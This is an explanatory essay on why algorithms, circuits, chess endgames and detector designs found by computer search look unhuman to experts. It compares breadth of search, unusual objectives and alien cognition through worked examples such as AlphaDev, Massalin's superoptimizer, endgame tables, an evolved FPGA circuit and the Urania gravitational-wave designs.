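# Wide Search, Unusual Objectives or Alien Thinking: Why Machine-Found Algorithms Look Unhuman

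## What counts as an unhuman result, and three ways to explain one

Computers can search for algorithms, circuits, game moves and mathematical constructions, and specialists sometimes find the results strange. An *unhuman result* is a correct output that experts say a person would be unlikely to produce. The term describes only the output and leaves open whether the machine thought about the problem in a way foreign to people, tried more possibilities than a person would have the patience to try, or pursued a goal that people rarely set themselves.

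A small example comes from sorting, or putting items in order. In 2023 Google DeepMind released short sorting routines that its AI system AlphaDev had built from single processor instructions. At one step, where the usual routine for three numbers finds the smallest of A, B and C, AlphaDev's finds only the smaller of A and B. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, wrote that this "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". The full paper, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), explains that an earlier step has ensured that B is no bigger than C, so the routine doesn't need to check C.

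We can infer very little about AlphaDev from the missing step. A system that understood the inequality would leave the check out, but so would a program that combined instructions blindly, tested each sequence on every ordering of three numbers, and kept the shortest one that worked.

When experts call a machine's result strange or alien, they are usually describing its output. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that players studying 55 games between copies of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, kept describing the moves as "amazing", "strange" and "alien". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a method for judging claims about machine cognition, starts from a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Systems with very different internal workings can behave alike, so good output is only one part of the evidence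 for any claim about what produced it. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that even a system with human-like judgments might reach them through internal representations that are nothing like ours.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is *breadth of search*. A programmer tries a few variants, most of them close to something familiar, while a machine can try millions, including some that work but that nobody would have had a reason to write. If breadth fully explains an unhuman result, any method that covers the same candidates with the same goal should find that result, or others just as odd, whether or not it contains a trained network.

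*An unusual objective* can produce odd results even when the search is narrow. People who write a sorting routine want it to be short, but they also want colleagues to be able to read and change it. A search that counts only instructions gives no weight to readability or ease of change. If this explanation is right, changing the objective should make the strangeness appear or disappear even when the system stays the same, and people who seriously pursued the same objective should start producing odd results too.

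In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system whose objective includes strangeness. They extracted 273 recurring ideas from 16,068 papers on language models and scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three. One trained network estimates coherence, meaning how plausibly the three ideas would appear together in a paper. Another estimates availability, meaning how well placed any existing community of researchers is to propose them. The system then ranks each combination by (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability, with both scores on a common scale. Using the same networks, it picks the combinations most like existing papers at β = 0 and the ones researchers are least likely to propose at β = 1, which are often less plausible.

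*Alien cognition* is the hypothesis that a system represents or reasons about a problem in ways people do not, and that this difference explains its output. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish several uses of the word "alien". Some writers mean abilities with an unfamiliar profile, and others mean goals. Artiles and colleagues mean ideas that people would be slow to think of but can follow once they see them. Pierucci and colleagues mean something stronger, an internal distinction that a model relies on and for which people have no adequate concept. Alien cognition, as an explanation of unhuman results, does not require this stronger sense. A way of representing the problem that people could learn to understand would still count, provided that people do not ordinarily use it and that it explains the result.

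The hypothesis predicts that researchers can find such a difference inside the system, and that altering it will change the odd output. A search without the trained network should also miss the result or need much more computation to find it, and the same unfamiliar patterns should appear under more than one objective.

The explanations can combine. A network might represent a problem in an unfamiliar way and use that representation to guide a very wide search for an objective that few engineers would choose. Evidence for one explanation can make another unnecessary without showing that it is false.

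### A search small enough to count by hand

Two boxes, X and Y, each hold a 0 or a 1. Addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and adding the same number twice changes nothing. Instruction P replaces the content of X with X + Y, and instruction Q replaces the content of Y with X + Y. The task is to swap the contents of the boxes.

The *search space* is the set of all candidates a method could in principle consider. Here it is every program of one, two or three instructions, 14 in total (2 + 4 + 8). The *objective* is the quantity the search is set to improve, in this case the number of instructions in a correct program, where fewer is better. *Exhaustive enumeration* means checking every candidate except any ruled out by proof.

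The boxes start with contents a and b. None of the six shorter programs works. For instance, P leaves a + b and b, and P followed by Q leaves a + b and a. The eight programs of three instructions give the following results.

| Program | X ends as | Y ends as | Exchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P P P | a + b | b | no |
| P P Q | a | a + b | no |
| P Q P | b | a | yes |
| P Q Q | a + b | b | no |
| Q P P | a | a + b | no |
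| Q P Q | b | a | yes |
| Q Q P | a + b | b | no |
| Q Q Q | a | a + b | no |

Two programs succeed, and both look peculiar. They use what programmers call the XOR swap and mostly treat as a curiosity. Most people would instead put one value in a third box, move the other across, and then bring the first one back. The enumeration found the XOR swap without using anything one could call an idea.

Running the same instruction twice in a row has no net effect, so the enumeration can skip every program that contains such a repeat. That leaves six of the fourteen programs and loses no shortest solution, so the search still counts as exhaustive.

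*Guided search* gives up that guarantee and examines only promising candidates. For the toy problem, a person might write a rule that continues after two instructions only if one box already holds its target value. PQ passes because Y holds a, and QP passes because X holds b. PP and QQ fail. A *learned model* is a trained network that proposes or scores candidates during a search, instead of such a rule or alongside it.

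*Monte Carlo tree search* explores sequences of moves selectively, spending more effort on those that have looked promising. In the toy example, it might start with P and finish the program at random several times. Neither of the two ways to finish PP works, but one of the two ways to finish PQ does. After a few trials the search can start to favour PQ, though it still occasionally tries other openings in case the early results were misleading. In AlphaDev, as Mankowitz and colleagues describe it, a network predicts which instructions look worth trying next in each unfinished program and how much reward will probably follow. The tree search uses both predictions, and the choices it ends up favouring become training data for the network. Quanta Magazine gives a similar account of AlphaGo, whose search favoured the lines of play that its network rated likely.

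Guidance matters because real search spaces grow fast. Even for sorting three numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues had to cover about 10³² programs in an exhaustive check, and they call the same check infeasible for four. The network does not have to be right every time. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026), on using learning to improve a classic sorting method, points out that the model can be uncertain about where to look while each candidate is still tested exactly.

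### Telling the explanations apart

The *replication test* runs a search with no learned model on the same objective and checks whether it finds the same result or equally strange ones. If it does, the result did not require alien thinking, though the original system may still have used it, since different processes can produce the same result. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. The plain search may have run out of time, in which case the network did contribute something, but a network can guide a search well by learning ordinary regularities.

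The comparison search also has to leave out the network. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs. They used nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model some of its earlier working programs matched or beat it on six. This is good evidence that much of the elaborate machinery is unnecessary, but it can't show that the learned model is unnecessary, because a language model wrote every candidate program.

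The same experiments show how much results depend on the search space. On one problem, where lower is better, all the methods had reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. A replication that changes the search space without reporting it is therefore not testing the same thing as the original experiment.

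In the *objective test* the system stays the same and the objective changes. The toy allows a version of this test. Adding a spare box and the six possible instructions for copying one box into another brings the total to eight instructions and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 three-step programs. Four of them exchange X and Y: the two peculiar ones and two that use the spare box in the ordinary way. All four tie on instruction count, but an objective that penalizes each box used favors the peculiar programs, and one that penalizes arithmetic favors the ordinary ones. If strangeness shifts like this in a real system, the objective is responsible for at least part of it, though the system may still represent the problem oddly under both objectives. Strangeness that survives the change might come from the system, but it might equally come from a restriction on the search space that stayed in place. A program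 described as the shortest may be shortest only within such a restriction. AlphaDev's makers reported that no program of fewer than 17 instructions sorts three numbers, but Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, then produced one of 14 with a loop and one of 15 that used other kinds of instruction.

It also helps to know how many of the correct solutions are strange. In the first toy both solutions were peculiar, so any successful search had to return a peculiar one. In the enlarged toy an unbiased search, one with no preference among correct answers, would return a peculiar one half the time. This count is rarely available for real problems, but Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers, all shorter than the standard routine. When nearly all the good solutions are odd, an odd answer is almost no evidence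 about who or what found it. The count does not explain how a system found any correct solution in a space where they are scarce. If ordinary solutions are plentiful and a system keeps returning strange ones, something is biasing it toward them, which could be the objective, the order of the search or the learned model.

People can often explain an unhuman result after seeing it. One inequality explains AlphaDev's missing step, and a few lines of algebra explain the XOR swap. A successful explanation shows that people can understand the result, but it isn't evidence that the system reached it by the same reasoning. When people can't explain a result, the reason may be length or tedium rather than a foreign concept. A minimal kind of explanation is nearly always available. An essay from the Future of Life Institute argues that people watching a strong chess program may as well drop psychological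 accounts of its moves, such as a fondness for moving its queen, and say only that the move leads to a win. That may be enough to predict the program, but it doesn't explain what happens inside it.

Only examining a system's internal workings gives direct evidence of alien cognition, and even that evidence needs interpretation. Take small networks that learn to add modulo a whole number, as hours wrap around on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two procedures that such networks can use. Both begin by placing each number on a circle. The Clock procedure stays on the circumference and has to multiply its inputs. The Pizza procedure averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then finds which pair of slices contains that point, a step that needs only absolute values. The sums don't reveal which procedure a network used. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract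 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders on division by several others. The two kinds of network therefore differ at one level of description and agree at another, so a claim that a machine thinks differently from people needs to specify the level.

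Pierucci and colleagues list three requirements for evidence of a foreign concept. Researchers should be able to locate the same internal structure across many contexts, altering it should change the model's behavior reproducibly, and attempts to label it in human terms should stay weak or unstable while the structure itself remains stable. The second requirement matters most for unhuman results, because a peculiar pattern that plays no part in producing the output can't explain it. They also warn that most existing tools start from a human concept and look for it in the network, so a failure to find foreign concepts may be due more to the tools than to the models. They argue mathematically that the possible distinctions among a network's internal states outnumber all finite descriptions, but this shows only that such concepts could exist. They say that whether trained models contain any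 is an empirical question.

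## Shortest programs and chess endgames found by exhaustive enumeration

Experts have found results strange even when the program that produced them had learned nothing. Two examples are a 1980s search for very short machine-code programs and the complete tables that computers build for chess positions with few pieces. Both methods start from fixed rules, those of a processor or those of chess, and work through every case. Neither uses a trained network, so alien cognition can't explain the strangeness, which must come from the breadth of the search, the objective or the problem itself.

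### The superoptimizer

Alexia Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), published under the name Henry Massalin, describes a program that finds the shortest sequence of processor instructions for a given job. The user supplies a working program and a list of allowed instructions. The superoptimizer tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until it finds one that does the same thing as the original. Because it tries shorter programs first, no shorter program built from those instructions can do the job.

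Her main example computes the sign of a number x, which is −1 if x is negative, 0 if it is zero and 1 if it is positive. A programmer would normally compare x with zero and jump to a different part of the program depending on the result. A standard compiler, which translates ordinary code into processor instructions, used nine instructions. Massalin estimated that most people writing directly for the processor would need eight, and that clever ones would need six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction program with no comparisons or jumps.

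The program uses two registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. Register d0 starts with x, and d1 starts with whatever an earlier calculation left there. The processor also keeps a carry, a single bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction borrows. Negative numbers begin with a 1 bit and all others with a 0 bit. The four instructions work as follows.

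1. *add d0,d0* doubles d0. This pushes the leading bit out into the carry, so the carry is 1 exactly when x is negative.
2. *subx d1,d1* subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1. The old content cancels, which leaves −1 if the carry was 1 and 0 if it was 0.
3. *negx d0* replaces d0 with 0 − d0 − carry. The subtraction has to borrow, and so sets the carry to 1, unless d0 and the carry are both zero.
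4. *addx d1,d1* doubles d1 and adds the carry. The answer is now in d1.

Here are the contents of d0, d1 and the carry, in that order, for three inputs.

| After | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | −5, any, any | 0, any, any | 5, any, any |
| add | −10, any, 1 | 0, any, 0 | 10, any, 0 |
| subx | −10, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| negx | 9, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −10, 0, 1 |
| addx | 9, **−1**, 1 | 0, **0**, 0 | −10, **1**, 0 |

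The program uses only the carry from the third instruction, not the new value of d0. This instruction also lets the program handle the most negative number that a 32-bit register can hold, −2,147,483,648. Doubling that number leaves zero in d0, as if x had been zero, but the second instruction has left the carry at 1, so the third still borrows and the answer is −1. Massalin doesn't mention this case when explaining the program, and the test inputs she lists for it, which run from −1,024 to 1,024, don't include it. Nobody designed this safeguard, and a program without it could have passed the same tests.

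Trying every program is practical only if each one can be tested quickly. Massalin's first version worked out a logical formula for each candidate and compared it with the formula for the target. It tested about 40 programs a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. The later version runs each candidate on a few inputs chosen to expose wrong programs early, and tests 50,000 a second. It rejects a candidate only for giving a wrong answer, so it never discards a correct program. It can let a wrong one through, so she checked the survivors by hand and found no errors. The search also skips any program containing a sequence that a shorter one could replace, much as the toy search with two boxes could skip repeated instructions.

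Even so, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The superoptimizer reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours, and Massalin put the practical limit at about 13. At 50,000 tests a second, five hours is enough to test 900 million programs, but a choice of only six instructions at each step gives 2.2 billion programs of length 12. The longest searches must therefore have used short instruction lists and skipped many candidates.

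The choice of available instructions affects how strange the result looks. On Intel's 8086 processor, the sign function needs only three instructions, because one instruction there replaces the first two above. For absolute value, Massalin excluded conditional jumps because they are slow on some processors, and got a program of five instructions. This restriction explains why the program looks odd and is longer than the usual method, which tests the number, jumps if it is positive and otherwise negates it.

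Another program found by the superoptimizer converts two decimal digits into an ordinary binary number. Some systems store each digit in its own four bits, so 47 is stored as 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. The obvious conversion separates the digits, multiplies the first by ten and adds the second. The superoptimizer's program instead takes the first digit's part of the stored number, 64, and shifts its bits to divide it by 8. It then subtracts the result, 8, from 71 three times, which gives 47. This works for any digits H and L because 16H + L − 3 × 2H = 10H + L. Massalin then had the superoptimizer build a converter for eight digits, in three stages. The first six of its 18 instructions use the two-digit program's method to convert four pairs of digits at once.

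Some short instruction sequences appeared in more than one program. The pair that extracts the sign of a number appears in both the sign program and the absolute-value program, and a sequence that picks one of two values depending on a third appears in the programs for minimum and maximum. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms. They recur because they are short ways of doing useful things on that processor, so their recurrence under different objectives is, on its own, weak evidence of alien cognition.

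Exhaustive search doesn't always produce something odd. Massalin found no neat trick for dividing by a constant. The programs multiplied by the reciprocal, and she took this as confirmation that division is inherently slow on the processors she had tried.

The superoptimizer delighted programmers. Torek (1988), in *ASPLOS*, a post to an online discussion group, copied out the routines and pointed out the exponential growth that limited the search. Baker (1994), in *Massalin's Superoptimizer paper*, called the work "One of the neatest hacks of all time!" Debray (1997), writing soon after the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was surprised that nobody had cited the superoptimizer as an example of what brute-force search does well and people do badly. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, wrote that it works by "sheer dumb luck", which is unfair because a search that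 tries everything doesn't depend on luck. None of them suggested that the machine thought in an unfamiliar way, since they knew how it worked and that was enough to explain its results.

Later superoptimizers mostly made the method easier to use. A version for the GCC compiler followed in 1992. By 2006 researchers had a system that ran the search in advance and stored the better replacements it found in a table, so that a compiler could look them up instead of searching again.

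### Chess endgames worked backwards from mate

Computers also play simple chess endings from stored answers. An *endgame table* covers every position with a given set of pieces and records the result of perfect play from each, usually with the number of moves it takes. Ken Thompson built an early table at Bell Laboratories for king and queen against king and rook.

*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) relays Thompson's account of the method. The program lists every legal position and marks each checkmate with a 0. It then takes back one move from each checkmate and marks every position it reaches with a 1, because the player to move can give mate. It marks a position with a 2 if every legal move from it leads to a 1, so the player to move can't escape. It continues, one half-move further from mate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark.

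A few positions with only a white king, a white queen and a black king are enough to show the process. Letters give the column of a square and numbers give the row.

| Mark | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | queen to b7 mates |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | queen to d7 mates |
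| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | both legal moves lead to a 1 |
| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | king to c6 leads to the 2 |

In the position marked 2, White's pieces cover b7, c7 and d7, so the black king can go only to b8 or d8, and White mates after either. In the position marked 3, White chooses the move, so one good move is enough. The procedure doesn't include the idea, found in chess manuals, of driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

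Queen against rook has 1.9 million positions, and according to Friedel the job took a Bell Labs mainframe half a day. Over 1.7 million positions received a mark, the highest being 61 half-moves, or 31 moves by the side with the queen. The count evidently stopped when the queen captured the rook, since the longest win takes 35 moves if counted to mate. *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, proposes a table of about two million six-bit entries, which would take up only 1.5 megabytes. To choose a move, a program only has to look up the positions it can reach and compare their numbers.

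In 1977 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against his chess computer, Belle, which chose its defensive moves from the table. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) reconstructs the two games. Browne began from a position that takes 31 perfect moves to win. He was allowed 50, in line with the chess rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He stopped after 45, when the win would have taken at least 54 moves in total. After a week of preparation he tried virtually the same position, rotated on the board, and won on the 50th move. He made 12 inaccurate moves in each game, which lengthened the win by 23 moves in the first and by 19 in the second, the most the limit allowed. Jansen doubts that Browne learned very much during the week, since the two games ran a similar course until about move 31.

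Other strong players struggled to win with the queen, as Browne had. When Friedel challenged them, they told him it was easy and then failed repeatedly. Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov tried it together, in a hurry, in a tournament press room. They also failed, and laughed in amazement at the defence. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* includes the grandmaster Artur Yusupov among those who failed.

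The players had reason to be confident. Jansen checked 24 master games that had reached this ending and found that the side with the queen had erred on 79 of its 245 moves and the side with the rook on 67 of its 241. These errors roughly cancelled out, and the queen won slightly faster than it would have with perfect play on both sides, so the ending looked easy in practice. Jansen estimates that a typical master could beat a perfect defender only from positions at most 14 moves deep. The computer's defence therefore seemed strange partly because players had only ever faced defenders who made mistakes.

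People could learn to cope with the defence. Friedel says that Peter Leko, then 14 and later a challenger for the world championship, failed in his first attempt to win the ending, worked out a method in bed that night, and played it flawlessly at breakfast. The grandmaster John Nunn later divided the defence into four stages and gave a way to break each one.

Endings with more pieces were more surprising. Since 1851 chess writers had thought that a knight could draw against two bishops in a particular corner position. The endgame magazine EG reported that Belle had shown that the bishops win from this position, and that winning the ending could take up to 66 moves without a capture. The table below gives some of the longest forced wins found since. "Conversion" means the first winning capture or promotion, or mate if that comes sooner, so those figures are lower than a count to mate would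 be.

| Pieces, including kings | Year | Moves | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (queen against rook) | 1977 | 31 | conversion |
| 6 (rook and knight against two knights) | 1991 | 243 | conversion (262 to mate) |
| 7 | 2006 | 517 | conversion (545 to mate) |
| 7 | 2012 | 549 | mate |
| 8 | 2021 | 584 | conversion |

The seven-piece record of 549 is final because those tables are complete. The eight-piece figure comes from a limited search, and work on the full eight-piece tables continues.

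Grandmasters can't follow these wins. ChessBase describes an experiment at a training camp in which Kasparov and four of the world's best analysts saw two positions from the middle of a win of more than 200 moves. The positions were eight precise moves apart, and they had to say which came first. After a few minutes they gave up, laughing, because the positions looked equivalent. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of such moves that "They are not human", and that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner does. People judge progress in an ending by signs such as a cornered king or an advancing pawn. Those signs seem to be missing for long stretches of these wins, and the table contains only a count of the moves remaining.

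Chess endgame play found by exhaustive enumeration is a clear case of an unhuman result. Anyone can learn the procedure in ten minutes, and a patient person could carry out each step by hand. Grandmasters find these endgames difficult because perfect play can depend on hundreds of exact details that no short description seems to capture.

The objective also affects play, even when the stored knowledge is complete. A program whose table counts moves to conversion will sometimes take a rook and mate on the third move, while one whose table counts moves to mate leaves the rook and mates on the second. Friedel reports that Thompson was bothered that the computer might give up its queen for a rook in a drawn position, because the result would be a draw either way. A human player would keep the queen and hope for a mistake. Jansen gave a program an aim closer to the human one. It defended with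 the rook and used the table, but it preferred positions in which people were likely to go wrong. Its opponents made larger errors on average than they did against a standard table program.

### Ned Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary lookup table to argue that behaving intelligently isn't enough to make something intelligent. He was arguing against the idea, derived from Alan Turing's test, that anything that can reply sensibly in any conversation is intelligent.

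Suppose a test lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so in principle people could write down every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. It would pass any test of that length, though it only looks up lines in a list. Block thought it obvious that such a machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

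Endgame tables are real machines of roughly this kind. Browne played two games against one, and by the ordinary standards of chess it outplayed him. Anyone who inferred from its moves that it was planning ahead, or that it understood the ending better than a grandmaster, would have been wrong about what was happening during the game. To this extent, the tables support Block's argument.

Endgame tables also avoid a complication in Block's example, where people choose the replies and, as he accepted, the intelligence on display is theirs. Nobody chose the moves in an endgame table, and Thompson didn't need to know how to play the ending well. The computer built the table beforehand by taking back moves and writing down numbers, which isn't alien even if it counts as thinking.

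The tables don't settle Block's larger claim, though, because a defender of Turing's idea can reply that a chess ending is too narrow a task to show intelligence. Block chose conversation for that reason, but a table covering conversation would be too large to build.

A chess table needs only one entry for each position, since the best move hardly ever depends on how the position arose. Tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18 terabytes when compressed. Friedel puts the number of positions with all 32 pieces at more than 10³⁵, and Thompson told him that storing them would mean dismantling a planetary system. In a conversation, the right reply depends on everything said so far, so a table would need an entry for each possible history. If the judge can choose from a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, which is surely too few, twelve exchanges produce 10³⁶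 histories. Nobody could build such a table for an hour's talk, so a machine that conversed sensibly for an hour would have to do something other than look up whole conversations.

Block anticipated this reply. His argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and even an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right about definitions, but the limits on what anyone can build matter when we ask what an actual machine's success is evidence of. If a machine performs well across a space far too large to store, that is some evidence that it does more than lookup.

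The superoptimizer didn't look up its answers either. It needed very little memory and could take on functions that nobody had given it before, but it only tried one program after another. So one has to rule out exhaustive search as well as storage before concluding anything more about how a program works, and the way to rule out search is to compare the number of candidates with the time available. Neither method is feasible for the whole game of chess, so a strong program must rely on regularities that hold across many positions, whether people wrote its rules of thumb or a neural network learned them. Chess players may already know those regularities. A program can also combine methods. Modern chess engines search and estimate while the board is full, then consult endgame tables once few pieces remain or an exchange would leave few, and an opponent can't tell from the moves when the change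 takes place.

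## An evolved circuit and computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors

Most engineering problems have far too many possible solutions to check them all. A guided search can still solve some of them without a learned model, by changing a design slightly, testing whether it works better, and repeating many thousands of times. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex made an electronic circuit this way, and three physicists later used a related method to design gravitational-wave detectors. Their searches scored designs on physical performance, not on how easy they were to understand, and specialists found some of the results absurd.

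### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. The chip is a grid of cells, each of which takes signals from its four neighbours, performs a simple logical operation and passes signals on. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. No string of bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

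The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, with its output settling at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people told him it couldn't be done. A cell passes a signal on in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long.

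He used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection.

1. Make 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string into the chip and play ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order. Score the string by how much the average output voltage differs between the two kinds.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. Make the other 49 from parents in the current generation, favouring high scorers. The best string can expect twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Seven times in ten, join the first part of one parent to the last part of another.
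5. Change a few bits at random, 2.7 per string on average.
6. Go back to step 2.

Thompson ran this for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests. Each test lasted five seconds, so the run took two to three weeks. The search was far longer than a person would have tolerated, but it covered almost none of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

A circuit that outputs a constant 5 volts should score zero because its average output is the same for both tones. So should one that copies its input, since the input is high half the time at either frequency. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, which gave copying circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on them until Thompson corrected for the difference. His earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, failed because a small improvement in voltage didn't raise the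 score.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input. By generation 2,550, the output followed wave shapes that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The behaviour looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

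To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded everything with no route to the output, which was about half of the cells and wires. Next he picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and undid the change if performance suffered. By his count, the circuit used 32 cells. But some cells that he had discarded as disconnected were necessary. Fixing the output of one of them badly degraded the circuit's performance, although no neighbouring cell was set to receive that output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

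A human designer would have had good reasons not to look for such a circuit. A logic gate is a group of transistors whose voltage varies continuously. Digital designers arrange gates so that the voltage is nearly always at one of two extremes, which lets them treat it as a 0 or a 1 and ignore the physics. They also divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts affect one another. Thompson points out that without these restrictions, a designer working on paper would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit. The genetic algorithm needed no equations because the chip itself produced the voltage to be scored. The score did not favour circuits that behave digitally inside, so selection did not confine the search to them.

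The same freedom made the circuit depend on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the experiment. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, and in each case the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

Thompson also expected the circuit to have trouble on another chip, since no two chips are physically identical. He didn't try a second chip in this experiment, but he moved the final population to a different ten-by-ten region of the same one. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would have tested the effect of changing the objective,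 because the score would have rewarded circuits that worked across chips and conditions. He hoped it would eliminate circuits that relied on the quirks of one chip, but he wasn't certain that the search would succeed.

As with the endgame tables, the process is easy to follow but the result is hard to explain. Even Thompson could only guess at part of how his circuit worked. Davidson writes in *Creatures from primordial silicone* that the same was true of a later Thompson circuit that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop".

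### Gravitational-wave detectors from a grid of mirrors

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The American observatory LIGO detects this with a laser beam split between two four-kilometre arms at right angles. When the light returns, a tiny difference in the arms' lengths changes how the two beams combine. People have improved this layout since the 1970s, mostly by adding mirrors that keep the light circulating. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that in 60 years researchers had explored only about ten fundamentally different layouts.

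Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for other detector designs. *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025. Ten optical elements can make more than 100 million layouts, each with its own continuous settings, so the physicists needed a way to avoid trying layouts one by one. They used a general template, a square grid in which each cell has four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a device that routes light according to its direction. Lasers and other light sources feed three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth.

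A mirror that lets all the light through is equivalent to no mirror. By adjusting transparency across the grid, an optimizer can add or remove mirrors gradually and so turn one layout smoothly into another. The smallest grid, three cells by three, has up to 187 adjustable numbers. One setting of the template reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors.

The search program, Urania, started from thousands of settings, many of them random. It ran 1,000 optimizations in parallel using a standard method, BFGS, which estimates how the score would respond to a small change in each of a design's parameters and then adjusts them all together. Urania favoured good designs when choosing which to develop further, added a little randomness to avoid getting stuck, and tried removing parts that made no difference. An ordinary physics simulator calculated each design's sensitivity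 at 100 frequencies. The score rewarded sensitivity and penalized laser power high enough to distort the optics or overload the detector. The search took about 1.5 million processor hours.

Progress came in jumps: after long stretches with hardly any improvement, a design acquired a new capability, which the search then refined. Each jump came from adjusting numbers to raise a score, but we would probably call it an insight if a person had made it. The method the physicists published contains no learned model, although they and the press describe Urania as AI.

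Krenn and colleagues first tuned more than 50 settings of the Voyager design separately for each target, so any design that still beat it had to have a better layout, not just better settings. They report 50 such designs in the text, but the breakdown by target adds up to 59.

| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
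| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

A detector twice as sensitive can pick up sources twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best neutron-star design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average across its band, so the paper predicts 68.7 times as many detections. Caltech Experimental Gravity gives a figure of about a 50-fold increase in volume.

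All these gains come from simulation, and the designs are only as realistic as the score. When Krenn and colleagues scored fewer than 100 frequencies, the search returned designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The main searches also left out the noise that heat causes in mirror coatings. The physicists later calculated this noise for their simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities between mirrors. They optimized them again with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, some beam splitters would have to be accurate to about 0.1%. Thompson's circuit had a similar weakness, since its score didn't require it to work when the temperature dropped.

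The early designs were hard to read. Rana Adhikari, who had led the team optimizing LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that "they looked like alien things or AI things". He complained that the program had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". If students had brought him such a design, he said, he would have called it ridiculous.

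Much of the clutter disappeared when the researchers simplified the designs. They pushed each mirror's transparency to one extreme or the other and kept the change if sensitivity hardly suffered. This usually left only a few lasers. The simplification comes close to testing the effect of the objective, because simplicity now counted. The early designs were evidently cluttered because their score did not penalize extra parts.

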